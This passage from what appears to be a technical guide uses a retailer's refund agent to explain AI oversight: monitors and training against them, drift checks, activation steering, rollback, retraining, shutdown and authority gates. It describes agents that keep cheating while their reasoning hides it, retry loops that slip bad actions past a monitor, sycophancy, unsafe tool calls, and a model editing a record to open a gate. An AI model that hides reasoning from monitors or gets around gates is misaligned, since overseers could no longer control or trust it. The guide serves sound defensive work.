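A monitor loses its value if training rewards the agent for not being flagged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that when reinforcement learning optimized strongly against a chain-of-thought monitor, the agents kept cheating while their reasoning came to look innocent. The paper therefore advises keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward unless there is a clear limit on how strongly training can optimize against it.

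Anthropic tries to follow the same rule, but discovered in spring 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. When it later put a real-time classifier into its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* likewise recommends against using an observer's reports to train the assistant.

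The retailer can cause a milder version of this problem without training anything. Suppose its software makes the agent try again each time the monitor flags an attempt, until one passes. If the monitor misses one bad attempt in ten, and the agent keeps making bad attempts, the chance that one gets through within seven tries is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. The log would then show a refund that passed its check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sending flagged runs to a person instead. OpenAI's reviewing agent lets Codex try another way after a refusal, but the software stops the run after repeated refusals.

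## Checking whether behaviour stays stable

A monitor that judges one refund at a time can miss a gradual change. If the refund agent becomes slightly more generous each week, every refund may look reasonable while the monthly total climbs. To detect this, the retailer needs to measure the agent's behaviour repeatedly and compare the results with a standard.

### What stability means

A system is stable if its behaviour returns to where it was, or stays near it, after a small disturbance. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives an exact version for systems that face continuing disturbances, known as input-to-state stability. If x(t) is the system's distance from its normal state at time t, the condition is

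|x(t)| ≤ f(|x(0)|, t) + g(largest disturbance so far)

The term f shrinks to zero over time, so the effect of the starting point fades. The term g is zero when nothing disturbs the system and grows with the size of the disturbance, so small disturbances can cause only small deviations.

An agent can be stable and still wrong, for example if it pays every false claim about a broken coffee machine, whatever else the customer writes. Stability also differs from consistency, which means giving the same answer when the same input is run again. An agent is consistent but unstable if it refuses a claim in ten runs out of ten, then approves it in ten out of ten once the customer adds an angry sentence. Another agent might approve a borderline claim in six runs out of ten, month after month, which is stable behaviour even though the answers are inconsistent.

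### Does drift level off?

Many people expect a model to drift further from its instructions the longer a conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this by comparing a model's output probabilities at each turn with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had read the same conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

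Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for output y, and p(y) is the reference model's. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the tested model gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5, D is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19.

Dongre and colleagues then describe how D changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

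In this equation, g is the model's systematic tendency (a different g from the one in the stability condition), η is random variation of limited size, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The resting level is the value of D at which the expected change is zero.

The simplest version is D(t+1) = aD(t) + b, where a is the share of drift that carries over and b is the drift that each turn adds. Setting D(t+1) equal to D(t) gives a resting level of b/(1 − a). For the refund agent, let D be the share of test claims that it decides differently than it would in a fresh conversation. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, D goes from 0 to 0.05, 0.09 and 0.122, and eventually levels off at 0.25. If a reminder of the refund rules in every turn lowers b to 0.02, D falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and then 0.196, and settles at 0.10. A single reminder helps only for a while, because b then goes back to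 0.05 and D climbs again. If a is 1, D has no resting level and grows by 0.05 a turn until every decision differs.

Dongre and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, models spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while new instructions pushed them towards a chatty style and personal anecdotes. The second used τ-bench, a published test that simulates a shop and an airline. The tested models played the customers rather than the service agent, so the results apply only indirectly to a refund agent.

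Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band in both experiments. On τ-bench, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the model. A judge model scored how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

The evidence for a pull back towards a resting level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in D as a function of D. Rewritten in terms of a, their fits give these values:

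| Model | Carry-over a, without and with reminders | Resting level, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.04, −0.25 | 1.8, 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.05, −0.01 | 14.8, 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43, −1.44 | 20.4, 17.6 |

Most of these carry-over values are close to zero, so one turn's divergence hardly affected the next. Numbers drawn at random around a fixed average would give the same result without any restoring force. A value of −1.44 would mean swings that grow from turn to turn, which contradicts a resting level. Reminders also raised the fitted level for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The 0.8 in the refund example is therefore only an illustration. The experiments do show that divergence didn't build up over these short conversations.

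*AMEL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that judge a series of items. The study placed 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in front of a test item, with either 90 per cent of them "yes" or 90 per cent "no". The resulting bias did not grow with the number of earlier verdicts.

Editing documents gave a very different result. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on documents over 20 interactions. Even the frontier models degraded the documents by 25 per cent on average, and performance after two interactions did not always predict performance after twenty. The results probably differ because a mistake in a file stays there until someone repairs it (a carry-over near 1), whereas a model writes each reply afresh. Notes that the retailer's agent writes into customer records and later rereads are therefore likely to cause more trouble than a long chat.

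### What variation between runs can predict

The retailer needs to know how much the agent varies when nothing has changed before it can treat a difference in behaviour as drift. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this kind of variation by repeating prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models. One measure is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. The other is word overlap, which is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

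At temperature 0, which should remove randomness from the choice of tokens, distinct answers made up 24 per cent of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was distinct. Nicholson measured only wording, so "We have refunded you" and "your refund is on its way" would count as distinct answers even though they report the same decision. Nicholson also did not test whether variation predicted failures.

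For an agent, the sequence of tool calls is more informative. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. To score the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run looks up the order, checks the rules and issues the refund, and another skips the check, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. When runs used very similar sequences, 90.2 per cent were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent otherwise.

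Differences in call details, such as search terms or dates, did not predict errors in Yagubyan's tasks. The retailer can't rely on that finding, because the refund amount is one of those details. A run that refunds $20 and one that refunds $200 on the same order have identical tool sequences.

Consistency is an imperfect guide to correctness. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching documents. Disagreement between runs predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, depending on the model. However, 61 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where it behaved consistently, following at most two different paths across its runs. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point across tasks. Two agents had similar success rates, 25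 and 26 per cent, but their consistency scores were 0.814 and 0.071.

### Combining measures into an index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index. Each runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability. The index averages them within four groups and then weights the groups:

index = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

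The last group covers reply length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. Rath computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

With these weights, serious failures can go unreported. If the score for the behavioural boundaries group falls to zero while the other three stay perfect, the index is 0.80, which raises no alarm. The tool-use group has three measures, so the one that tracks changes in the values an agent passes to its tools has a weight of about 0.08. If the refund agent's amounts became completely unlike its earlier ones and nothing else changed, the index would still be about 0.92.

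Nobody has shown that the index predicts failures in a real system. Rath simulated 847 workflows, in which drifting agents completed 50.6 per cent of their tasks and stable ones 87.3 per cent. The simulation's design shaped that gap. The comparison is also partly circular, because the rate of human intervention is both part of the index and one of the outcomes. Rath leaves predicting drift from early behaviour to future work. The twelve measures are a useful list to choose from, but the retailer should track each one separately.

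### A stability check for the refund agent

The retailer should first choose a feature that it can read and that matters for losses, such as the decision and the amount on a fixed set of claims. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that engineers made jet engines controllable by sensing a few relevant quantities, without describing the whole engine mathematically. Whoever runs the model could also track a feature of its activations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one candidate, an "Assistant Axis" along which models drift away from their usual persona in long conversations.

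The next step is to measure a baseline. Suppose the retailer writes 100 proper and 100 improper claims and runs each one ten times, always in a new conversation. The agent approves the improper claim in 40 of 1,000 runs, or 4 per cent. A second round on another day gives 4.6 per cent, so a later reading of 5 per cent is no reason for alarm. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, replaces pass and fail with three verdicts. For the retailer, these could be "stable", "unstable" and "too few runs to tell".

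The retailer then disturbs the agent in ways that could happen in practice. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) starts paired runs from the same point in a task and varies only whether the information the agent sees is current, stale (from an earlier state) or missing. A stale order record might omit a refund issued an hour ago, and the agent might then pay it again. Querying the order system again would reveal the earlier refund, but asking the agent to reconsider would not. The paper also varies how many actions the agent takes before this recovery step. If the agent issues the second refund before it queries again, the retailer can avoid paying twice only by cancelling that payment.

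The retailer can measure recovery as the share of disturbed runs that recover, as *When Tools Fail* (2026) does. That study counts a run as recovered if the agent retries after a temporary fault, finds another route or sensibly gives up on an impossible task. If the agent queries again or refers the claim to a clerk in 85 of 100 runs with a stale record, its recovery rate is 85 per cent. The retailer should also record how much computation each run takes, because *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that disturbed runs could take much more even when they succeeded. It also found that agents often passed on altered information without noticing the change.

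The speed of recovery gives an estimate of the carry-over, a. Suppose the agent handles several claims in one conversation, and a run of easy approvals raises its approval rate for improper claims from 4 to 24 per cent. Over the next two claims, the rate falls to 20 and then 16.8 per cent. The excess over the baseline shrinks from 20 points to 16 and then 12.8, so a is 0.8 and half of the effect disappears in about three claims. If the excess doesn't shrink, the agent should start a new conversation for each claim.

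#### How often to check

The best interval depends on what a check costs and what a late discovery costs. If the retailer checks every T days, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. With a cost of c per check, r changes per day and a loss of L for each day that a change goes unnoticed, the expected daily cost is

c/T + rLT/2

This is smallest when T = √(2c/(rL)). Suppose the 2,000 runs of a check cost $20, and a change in the model would raise unauthorised refunds from 100 to 300 a month. The extra loss would be $40,000 a month, or about $1,333 a day.

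Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) provide a rough value for r in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the retailer should check about every three and a half days. If only one change in ten were that harmful, the best interval would be about eleven days.

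#### Noticing that the model has changed

Chauvin and colleagues also offer a test cheap enough to run every hour. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities that the provider returns for the most likely tokens. These values vary a little between identical requests, so the test averages several samples from each of two periods, then computes the mean absolute difference between the periods across tokens. If two tokens average −0.5 and −1.5 in the first period and −0.7 and −1.1 in the second, the difference is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is large, the test shuffles the samples between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

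In trials on altered copies of five models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly use would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The retailer could run it all the time and repeat the full check after each alarm. But only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on a large model marketplace returned log probabilities, and the method can't show what changed. Two of the providers Chauvin and colleagues contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

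Detection can also be slow. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes hourly tests that detected most deliberate changes at the next reading but took 18 readings to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The retailer's agent handles about 14 refunds an hour, so it would handle about 250 in those 18 hours.

After any update, the retailer must recheck its monitors as well as the agent. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested linear readouts like the one in *The Agent Knew* by replacing the underlying model while leaving the readouts and their thresholds unchanged. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. At that rate, the retailer would get about 1,500 false alarms a month instead of 100.

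The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main comparisons, so a test of ranking would have missed the problem. If an update adds 1.5 to every score, bad refunds still rank above good ones, but a good refund that scored 4 now scores 5.5 and crosses a threshold of 5. Shire and Kim fixed this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which returned the false alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase.

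A contract that fixes the model version would leave fewer updates to look for, but it would not cover changes to the retailer's own software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that recovery from errors is a property of the software around a model, because that software controls what the model sees at each step. A change in how the software summarises old messages is therefore also a reason to repeat the check.

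### Limits of the check

In principle, one could compute stability from the network itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, write the error in a chain of reasoning as

error(t+1) ≈ (I + J) × error(t) + noise

The matrix J describes how a small change in the model's internal state affects its next update, and I is the identity matrix. Errors can grow from step to step if the largest eigenvalue of I + J exceeds 1 in absolute value. Finding the eigenvalues for a state of d numbers takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 500 billion per step when d is 8,000, and the result holds only near the text the model is processing. Li and colleagues therefore estimate instability from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text, which takes much less computation but is less direct.

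Theorems about whole agents have the same problem as Kalman's rank tests. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives stability conditions but says their assumptions may be hard to verify for language models. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have no access to a deployed system's true state space.

Tests of behaviour avoid this problem but cover only the cases they include. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 of their questions about governance. The test would not have detected a supplier swapping one model for the other. Qin and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of probes certifies only what it probes, and they recommend using it as a tripwire. A larger set helps but can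 still miss a rare fault, and rerunning the same claims will not find it, so the retailer should replace some of its test claims each time.

A check can detect a fault, but it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If a check reveals the tripled losses and the manager takes two weeks to respond, the retailer loses another $18,700. The retailer should decide beforehand what to do when a check fails, such as having a clerk approve every refund until someone has found the cause. If the drift built up within a conversation, starting a new one may be enough. A fault in the model itself calls for new instructions, steering or further training.

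## Correcting a model that misbehaves

Suppose a stability check shows that the refund agent now approves 12 per cent of improper test claims, up from 4 per cent. Somebody then has to change the agent. The available corrections differ in how soon they work and how much of the agent's behaviour they affect:

| Correction | Takes effect | Affects | Evidence that should trigger it | What it leaves uncorrected |
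|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering activations | With the current token | One feature, in the runs where the software intervenes | A sensor reading outside its permitted band | The cause, and any fault the sensor doesn't measure |
| Changing the instructions | With the next request | Every new request | A repeated mistake that a written rule can describe | Cases where the model ignores the rule |
| Returning to an earlier version | In hours or a day | Every request | A check that the old version passes and the new one fails | Faults that both versions share |
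| Retraining | In days to months | Every later use of the model | A fault that persists under new instructions and in every available version | Situations that nobody trained for or tested |
| Withdrawal | In minutes | Everything the agent does | Serious harm that continues while nobody has a narrower remedy | Harm already done, and the customers still waiting for refunds |

Withdrawal is quick, but it comes last because it is the least targeted of the five corrections. The retailer doesn't have to try them one at a time, since a fast one can limit the losses while people prepare a slower one.

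### The smallest correction to the activations

Steering starts with a sensor. Amo Alonso and Pavone use a linear readout, the same kind of formula that Fayyazi and colleagues used to forecast violations:

ζ = W · h + b

Here h holds the activations at one layer, W and b are fixed, and ζ is the estimated strength of a feature, such as the agent's inclination to pay. The developer chooses a permitted band from ζmin to ζmax, and the software adds nothing while ζ is inside it.

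If ζ is above ζmax, the software adds the shortest vector u that brings the reading back to the limit. (Going further inside the band would take a longer vector.) The new reading is W · (h + u) + b, so u must satisfy

W · u = ζmax − ζ

Any u has a part that points along W and a part at right angles to it. The second part contributes nothing to W · u and only makes u longer, so the shortest solution has the form u = kW. Substituting this gives k|W|² = ζmax − ζ, and therefore

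u = (ζmax − ζ) W / |W|²

For a reading below the band, ζmin takes the place of ζmax.

If W = (3, 4), b = 0, the upper limit is 2 and h = (2, 1), the reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, which is 8 too high. Since |W|² = 25, the correction is −8/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). The activations become (1.04, −0.28), and the new reading is 3.12 − 1.12 = 2. The correction has length 1.6, while lowering only the second activation to get the same reading would take a change of 2.

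Many other steering methods add the same vector every time. A vector that lowers every reading by 8 would also bring 10 down to 2, but it would leave 14 at 6, still over the limit, and push a harmless reading of 1 down to −7.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) proved in *LiSeCo* that the formula gives the shortest correction at any one layer. Their software applies it at many layers in turn, and the total correction may be larger than necessary because a change at one layer alters the activations at the next. Finding the best combination of corrections would take far more computation for every token.

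The formula guarantees the sensor's reading. It would guarantee the text only if that reading matched the output's eventual score for every possible set of activations, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge is rarely the case.

### Results on a language model and a robot

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on three small language models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B. They trained sensors for toxicity, negative sentiment and language, then steered from about the eighth layer onwards. The corrected readings fell inside the chosen band. As the researchers tightened the limit, toxic and negative replies became steadily rarer, but even the strictest limit did not eliminate either kind. Llama's text stayed about as natural as before, measured by how well another language model could predict it.

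Switching from English to Spanish worked best. A language classifier gave Llama's steered replies an average probability of 0.987 of being Spanish, compared with 0.783 for steering a single middle layer. Steering every layer also reached 0.987, but made the text much less predictable to another model.

The sensor is less reliable on kinds of text missing from its training data, such as computer code. When the prompts were code, Llama's score fell to 0.889. The score for Google's Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.913 to 0.287, often because the model switched to French or Portuguese instead.

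Steering also worked less well once the text showed the fault, so Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend using it to prevent faults rather than repair them. If the refund agent has already written "your refund is approved", the next tokens will tend to be consistent with that sentence.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the same formula to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot arm's movements. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice:

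| Preferred choice | No correction | Different wording of the task | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

Steering increased computing time by about 1 per cent. Amo Alonso and Pavone add that the method made a simulated robot move more slowly without reducing its success at its tasks.

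The two perfect scores come from 50 runs each, so the true failure rates could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety and that later steering can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out. The robot still took the mug by the rim, with a finger in the coffee, in 26 per cent of runs. When the aim was simply to limit how high the arm lifted an object, cutting off the commanded movement at that height also worked well.

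### Steering agents that call tools

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested steering on tool calls. Their scenarios pair harmful requests, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, with tools that could carry them out. A model sometimes refuses in words but makes the call anyway, so the researchers counted the calls.

The method adds a fixed push to the activations and has no permitted band. It runs each request four times and takes a weighted average of the activations to find a direction associated with unsafe responses. Each request's weight is its share of unsafe responses minus the average share. If the average is 25 per cent, a request with two unsafe responses out of four has a weight of +0.25, and a request with none has a weight of −0.25. Pushing the activations against this direction should make unsafe calls rarer.

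The test also included a version with an added instruction to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests. Put side by side, the results show how steering compares with changing the instructions. Each figure is the share of about 800 responses that contained an unsafe call:

| Model | No correction | Added instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
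| Ministral-3-8B | 20.6% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 18.6% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 0% | – |

Steering helped wherever the researchers could use it, but the instruction did better in three of the four models where the two can be compared. A retailer that rents its model and can't change the activations can still give it an instruction. It makes sense to try an instruction first, as long as someone checks that the model follows it. Bonás and colleagues did not test whether steering away from unsafe calls helps further when the instruction is already in place.

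The steering results for the two larger models came from directions found in smaller related models. Bonás and colleagues used harmless requests to learn how the smaller model's activations correspond to the larger one's, then translated the direction. Transfer between languages was less reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction found in the language of the request cut unsafe calls by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 20 for a direction found in another language. For Hindi requests, the reductions were 40 and 5 points.

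The researchers found no usable strength for Qwen3.5-9B. They chose strengths on a separate set of scenarios, where Qwen made no relevant calls in 340 responses, so there was nothing to reduce. Yet it made 19 unsafe calls in the 800 responses of the final test. The refund agent would pose the same problem, since only one refund in a hundred is bad. A partial remedy is to study a compressed copy of the model, if the copy misbehaves more often. Qwen's compressed copy produced twice as many unsafe responses as the original on the scenarios used to find the direction.

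It is also unclear what the direction represents. On the harmful requests, it was almost identical to the direction for making any tool call. In steering to increase unsafe calls in Llama-3.1-70B, a direction computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the real one. Still, steering to reduce unsafe calls did not simply stop the models from using tools. On 914 ordinary tasks that required a tool, Llama-3.1-8B made a call in 903 with steering and 911 without it.

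Its calls became slightly less accurate, with 811 correct instead of 834. If these rates carried over to refunds, steering would prevent about 38 of the 100 bad refunds and spoil about 250 of the 9,900 good ones. Llama-3.1-70B lost no accuracy, so by the same calculation steering would prevent 73 bad refunds and spoil none of the good ones. The retailer would need to know which of the two models its own agent resembles. Steering only when a monitor flags an action, as Fayyazi and colleagues did, would spare most good refunds.

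All these figures depend on which language model judged the calls. For Llama-3.1-70B, two further judges, Claude and Grok, disagreed on 59 per cent of the 952 calls that both examined. Claude counted 429 unsafe responses before steering and 120 after, while Grok counted 146 and 47. By either count, steering removed roughly 70 per cent of the unsafe responses. The relative effect is therefore better established than the number of unsafe calls.

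Bonás and colleagues also ran 400 tasks in simulated environments where the tools really executed. Steering reduced the share of unsafe runs from 59.5 to 41.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but had no clear effect in Ministral-3-8B.

The same access can do harm. Reversing the push raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of unsafe calls from zero to 77 per cent, even though the model was instructed to refuse harmful requests. Whoever runs the model should protect the ability to edit activations as carefully as the retailer protects its payment system.

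### Returning to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions.

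OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

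Before the launch, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery.

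The training had a similar weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well.

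If the retailer suspects that a model update caused the problem, it can run the same test claims through the old and new versions. If the old version approves 4 per cent of improper claims and the new one approves 12 per cent, returning to the old version should help. If both approve 12 per cent, the cause is probably somewhere else, such as the agent's instructions or the software that supplies its order records. The retailer should save the instructions, the surrounding software and the monitors' thresholds with each model version so that it can restore them together, because an old model with new settings is another untested combination.

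Going back to the earlier version also removes whatever the update improved. If the new version was better at spotting forged receipts, the retailer has to weigh that gain against the losses from improper approvals.

### Retraining the model

When no earlier version is free of the fault and new instructions don't help, the developer has to change the weights. This training can be quick. Bonás and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights for Qwen3.5-9B on 55 unsafe responses. Each run took about 16 minutes on a single processor and raised the share of unsafe calls from zero to about 60 per cent. The experiment made the model worse on purpose, so it doesn't show that 55 good examples would repair one. It suggests that much of the time in a careful repair should go into finding out what else the training changed, since the effects of training on other behaviour are hard to predict.

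The choice of training examples also matters. Suppose the developer trains the refund agent only on conversations in which expert clerks did everything right. These clerks never promised a refund by mistake, so the agent sees no example of how to take such a promise back. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this as a gap between the situations in the demonstrations and those the model reaches, and small errors can widen it with every step. One remedy, called dataset aggregation, is to let the agent work, ask an expert for the right action in the situations it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again.

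In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves too far from a trusted earlier version. This limits accidental damage, but Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that it doesn't repair a faulty reward. If the retailer shortened its return period from sixty days to thirty, training on customer-service ratings from before the change would still reward the model for following the old rule.

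### Undoing what the agent did

These corrections can fix the model, but none of them recovers money already lost. Suppose a bad update triples unauthorised refunds to 300 a month, and the retailer takes five days to notice and restore the old version, as OpenAI did. In that time the agent handles about 1,667 refunds, of which about 50 are unauthorised, at a cost of $10,000.

Recovering the money is a separate job, which starts with a list of the affected cases. The log should therefore record which version of the model and its instructions was used for each refund. At half a minute per case, a clerk could read all 1,667 in about 14 hours. If, as in the earlier audit, the clerk recognises 80 per cent of the mistaken refunds and the retailer recovers a quarter of the money from those, it gets back $2,000.

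Some effects cannot be reversed, such as a confirmation message that the customer has already read. If the agent sent one customer's address to another, the recipient still has the address after the retailer deletes the message from its server. The retailer can only compensate people for such effects or warn them. Likewise, OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o but could not undo what users had done on the sycophantic version's advice.

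*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with a case in which both the correction and the attempt to limit the effects fell short. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic repeated the experiment with improved models and a second agent as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved considerably. But when the same system ran a machine at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5, which a later fix to the model would not have recovered.

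Gardhouse and colleagues use the case to criticise the European Union's AI Act. They think the Act tacitly assumes that people can set a system's bounds when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They also argue that occasional monitoring doesn't equip regulators to intervene in an agent's actions. This criticism is especially strong for irreversible actions, because a regulator who learns of one from the next periodic report can only affect later actions.

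The faulty agent's errors may also affect the corrected agent. If the faulty agent wrote "identity confirmed, no photograph needed" in a customer's record, the corrected agent may read the note next month and approve a false claim because of it. Conversations that were open during the change have the same problem, since the corrected agent continues from whatever the faulty one said. The retailer should remove or mark the notes from the affected days and restart open conversations.

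### When an abrupt stop does harm

Switching off an agent halfway through a task can cause new errors. Suppose the refund agent marks an order as refunded and then sends the payment. If someone stops it between the two steps, the customer gets no money but the record shows the case is closed. If the agent instead sends the payment first and is stopped before marking the order, it may find no record of the refund when restarted and pay again. The payment software can prevent double payment by giving each refund a unique reference number and refusing to process a refund with the same number twice.

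Interrupting a machine can cause physical harm. Cutting the power to a robot arm that holds a full mug of coffee may spill the coffee, while letting the arm finish its movement would put the mug safely on the table. Changing models can also cause problems. OpenAI spread its rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, but this kept users exposed to the faulty version for longer.

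In an orderly shutdown, the agent finishes or reverses its open tasks and gets no new ones. Whether there is time depends on what the agent might do in the meantime. Suppose twelve conversations are open, each abandoned one costs the retailer $10 in staff time and goodwill, and an orderly shutdown takes ten minutes. Stopping at once would cost $120. In ten minutes the agent would issue two or three refunds, and if 3 per cent are bad, the expected loss is about $14, so the orderly shutdown is better.

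If a fraudster has found a wording that works every time and all of those refunds are bad, the expected loss rises to about $470, and the retailer should stop the agent immediately. A hold on outgoing payments would make the choice easier, because the agent could finish its conversations without any money being paid out.

The retailer also needs a plan for the customers who arrive after the shutdown. The agent handles about 333 refunds a day, and even at the tripled rate of bad refunds, 323 of them are proper. Shutting it down for a day prevents $2,000 in bad refunds, but if nobody else can process claims and each delayed proper refund costs the retailer more than about $6.20, the shutdown costs more than it saves. If clerks are ready to take over, honest customers might hardly notice. The retailer should rehearse the handover, since a government may order a withdrawal that leaves no time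 for an orderly shutdown.

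## Gating what the system is allowed to do

A corrected agent can still propose a bad refund. With an authority gate, the model can only propose a payment, and a separate program decides whether to make it. The gate needs no access to the model's weights or activations, so a retailer can build one around a rented model.

### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a simple version called the Command Gate. It works in three steps:

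1. The model proposes an action by choosing a type from a fixed list and filling in the parameters that this type requires.
2. A checking program compares the proposal with a written policy and returns "allow" or "deny". The program contains no language model, and it always gives the same answer to the same proposal in the same context.
3. If the answer is "allow", a trusted piece of software turns the proposal into a real call. The model never issues that call itself.

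The refund agent's list might contain LookUpOrder(order), Refund(order, amount, reason) and SendMessage(order, text). For the broken coffee machine, the model proposes Refund(4417, 200, "damaged"). The checking program confirms that order 4417 belongs to the logged-in customer, is less than thirty days old, cost at least $200, and has not already been refunded. If the model instead writes "transfer $200 to this account", nothing happens, because the list has no such action.

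Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem about this design. If the checking program works correctly and every action passes through it, no output of the model can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the policy denies. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the hard part is making the assumptions true.

Gating assumes that every action passes through the gate. An agent that knows the payment system's password can pay without the gate's approval. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that can add the credential itself when it releases a request. If the retailer keeps the password only in the gate, a payment request that bypasses the gate will fail.

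The model must also be unable to alter the gate. *Agenra* (2026) describes a design with a mathematically verified checking program, in which the agent may request actions but may not change the policy, register the values that the policy relies on, or issue approvals. The restriction on registering values is easy to overlook. If the retailer's policy requires "identity confirmed" in a customer record that the model can edit, the model can open the gate by adding those words to the record.

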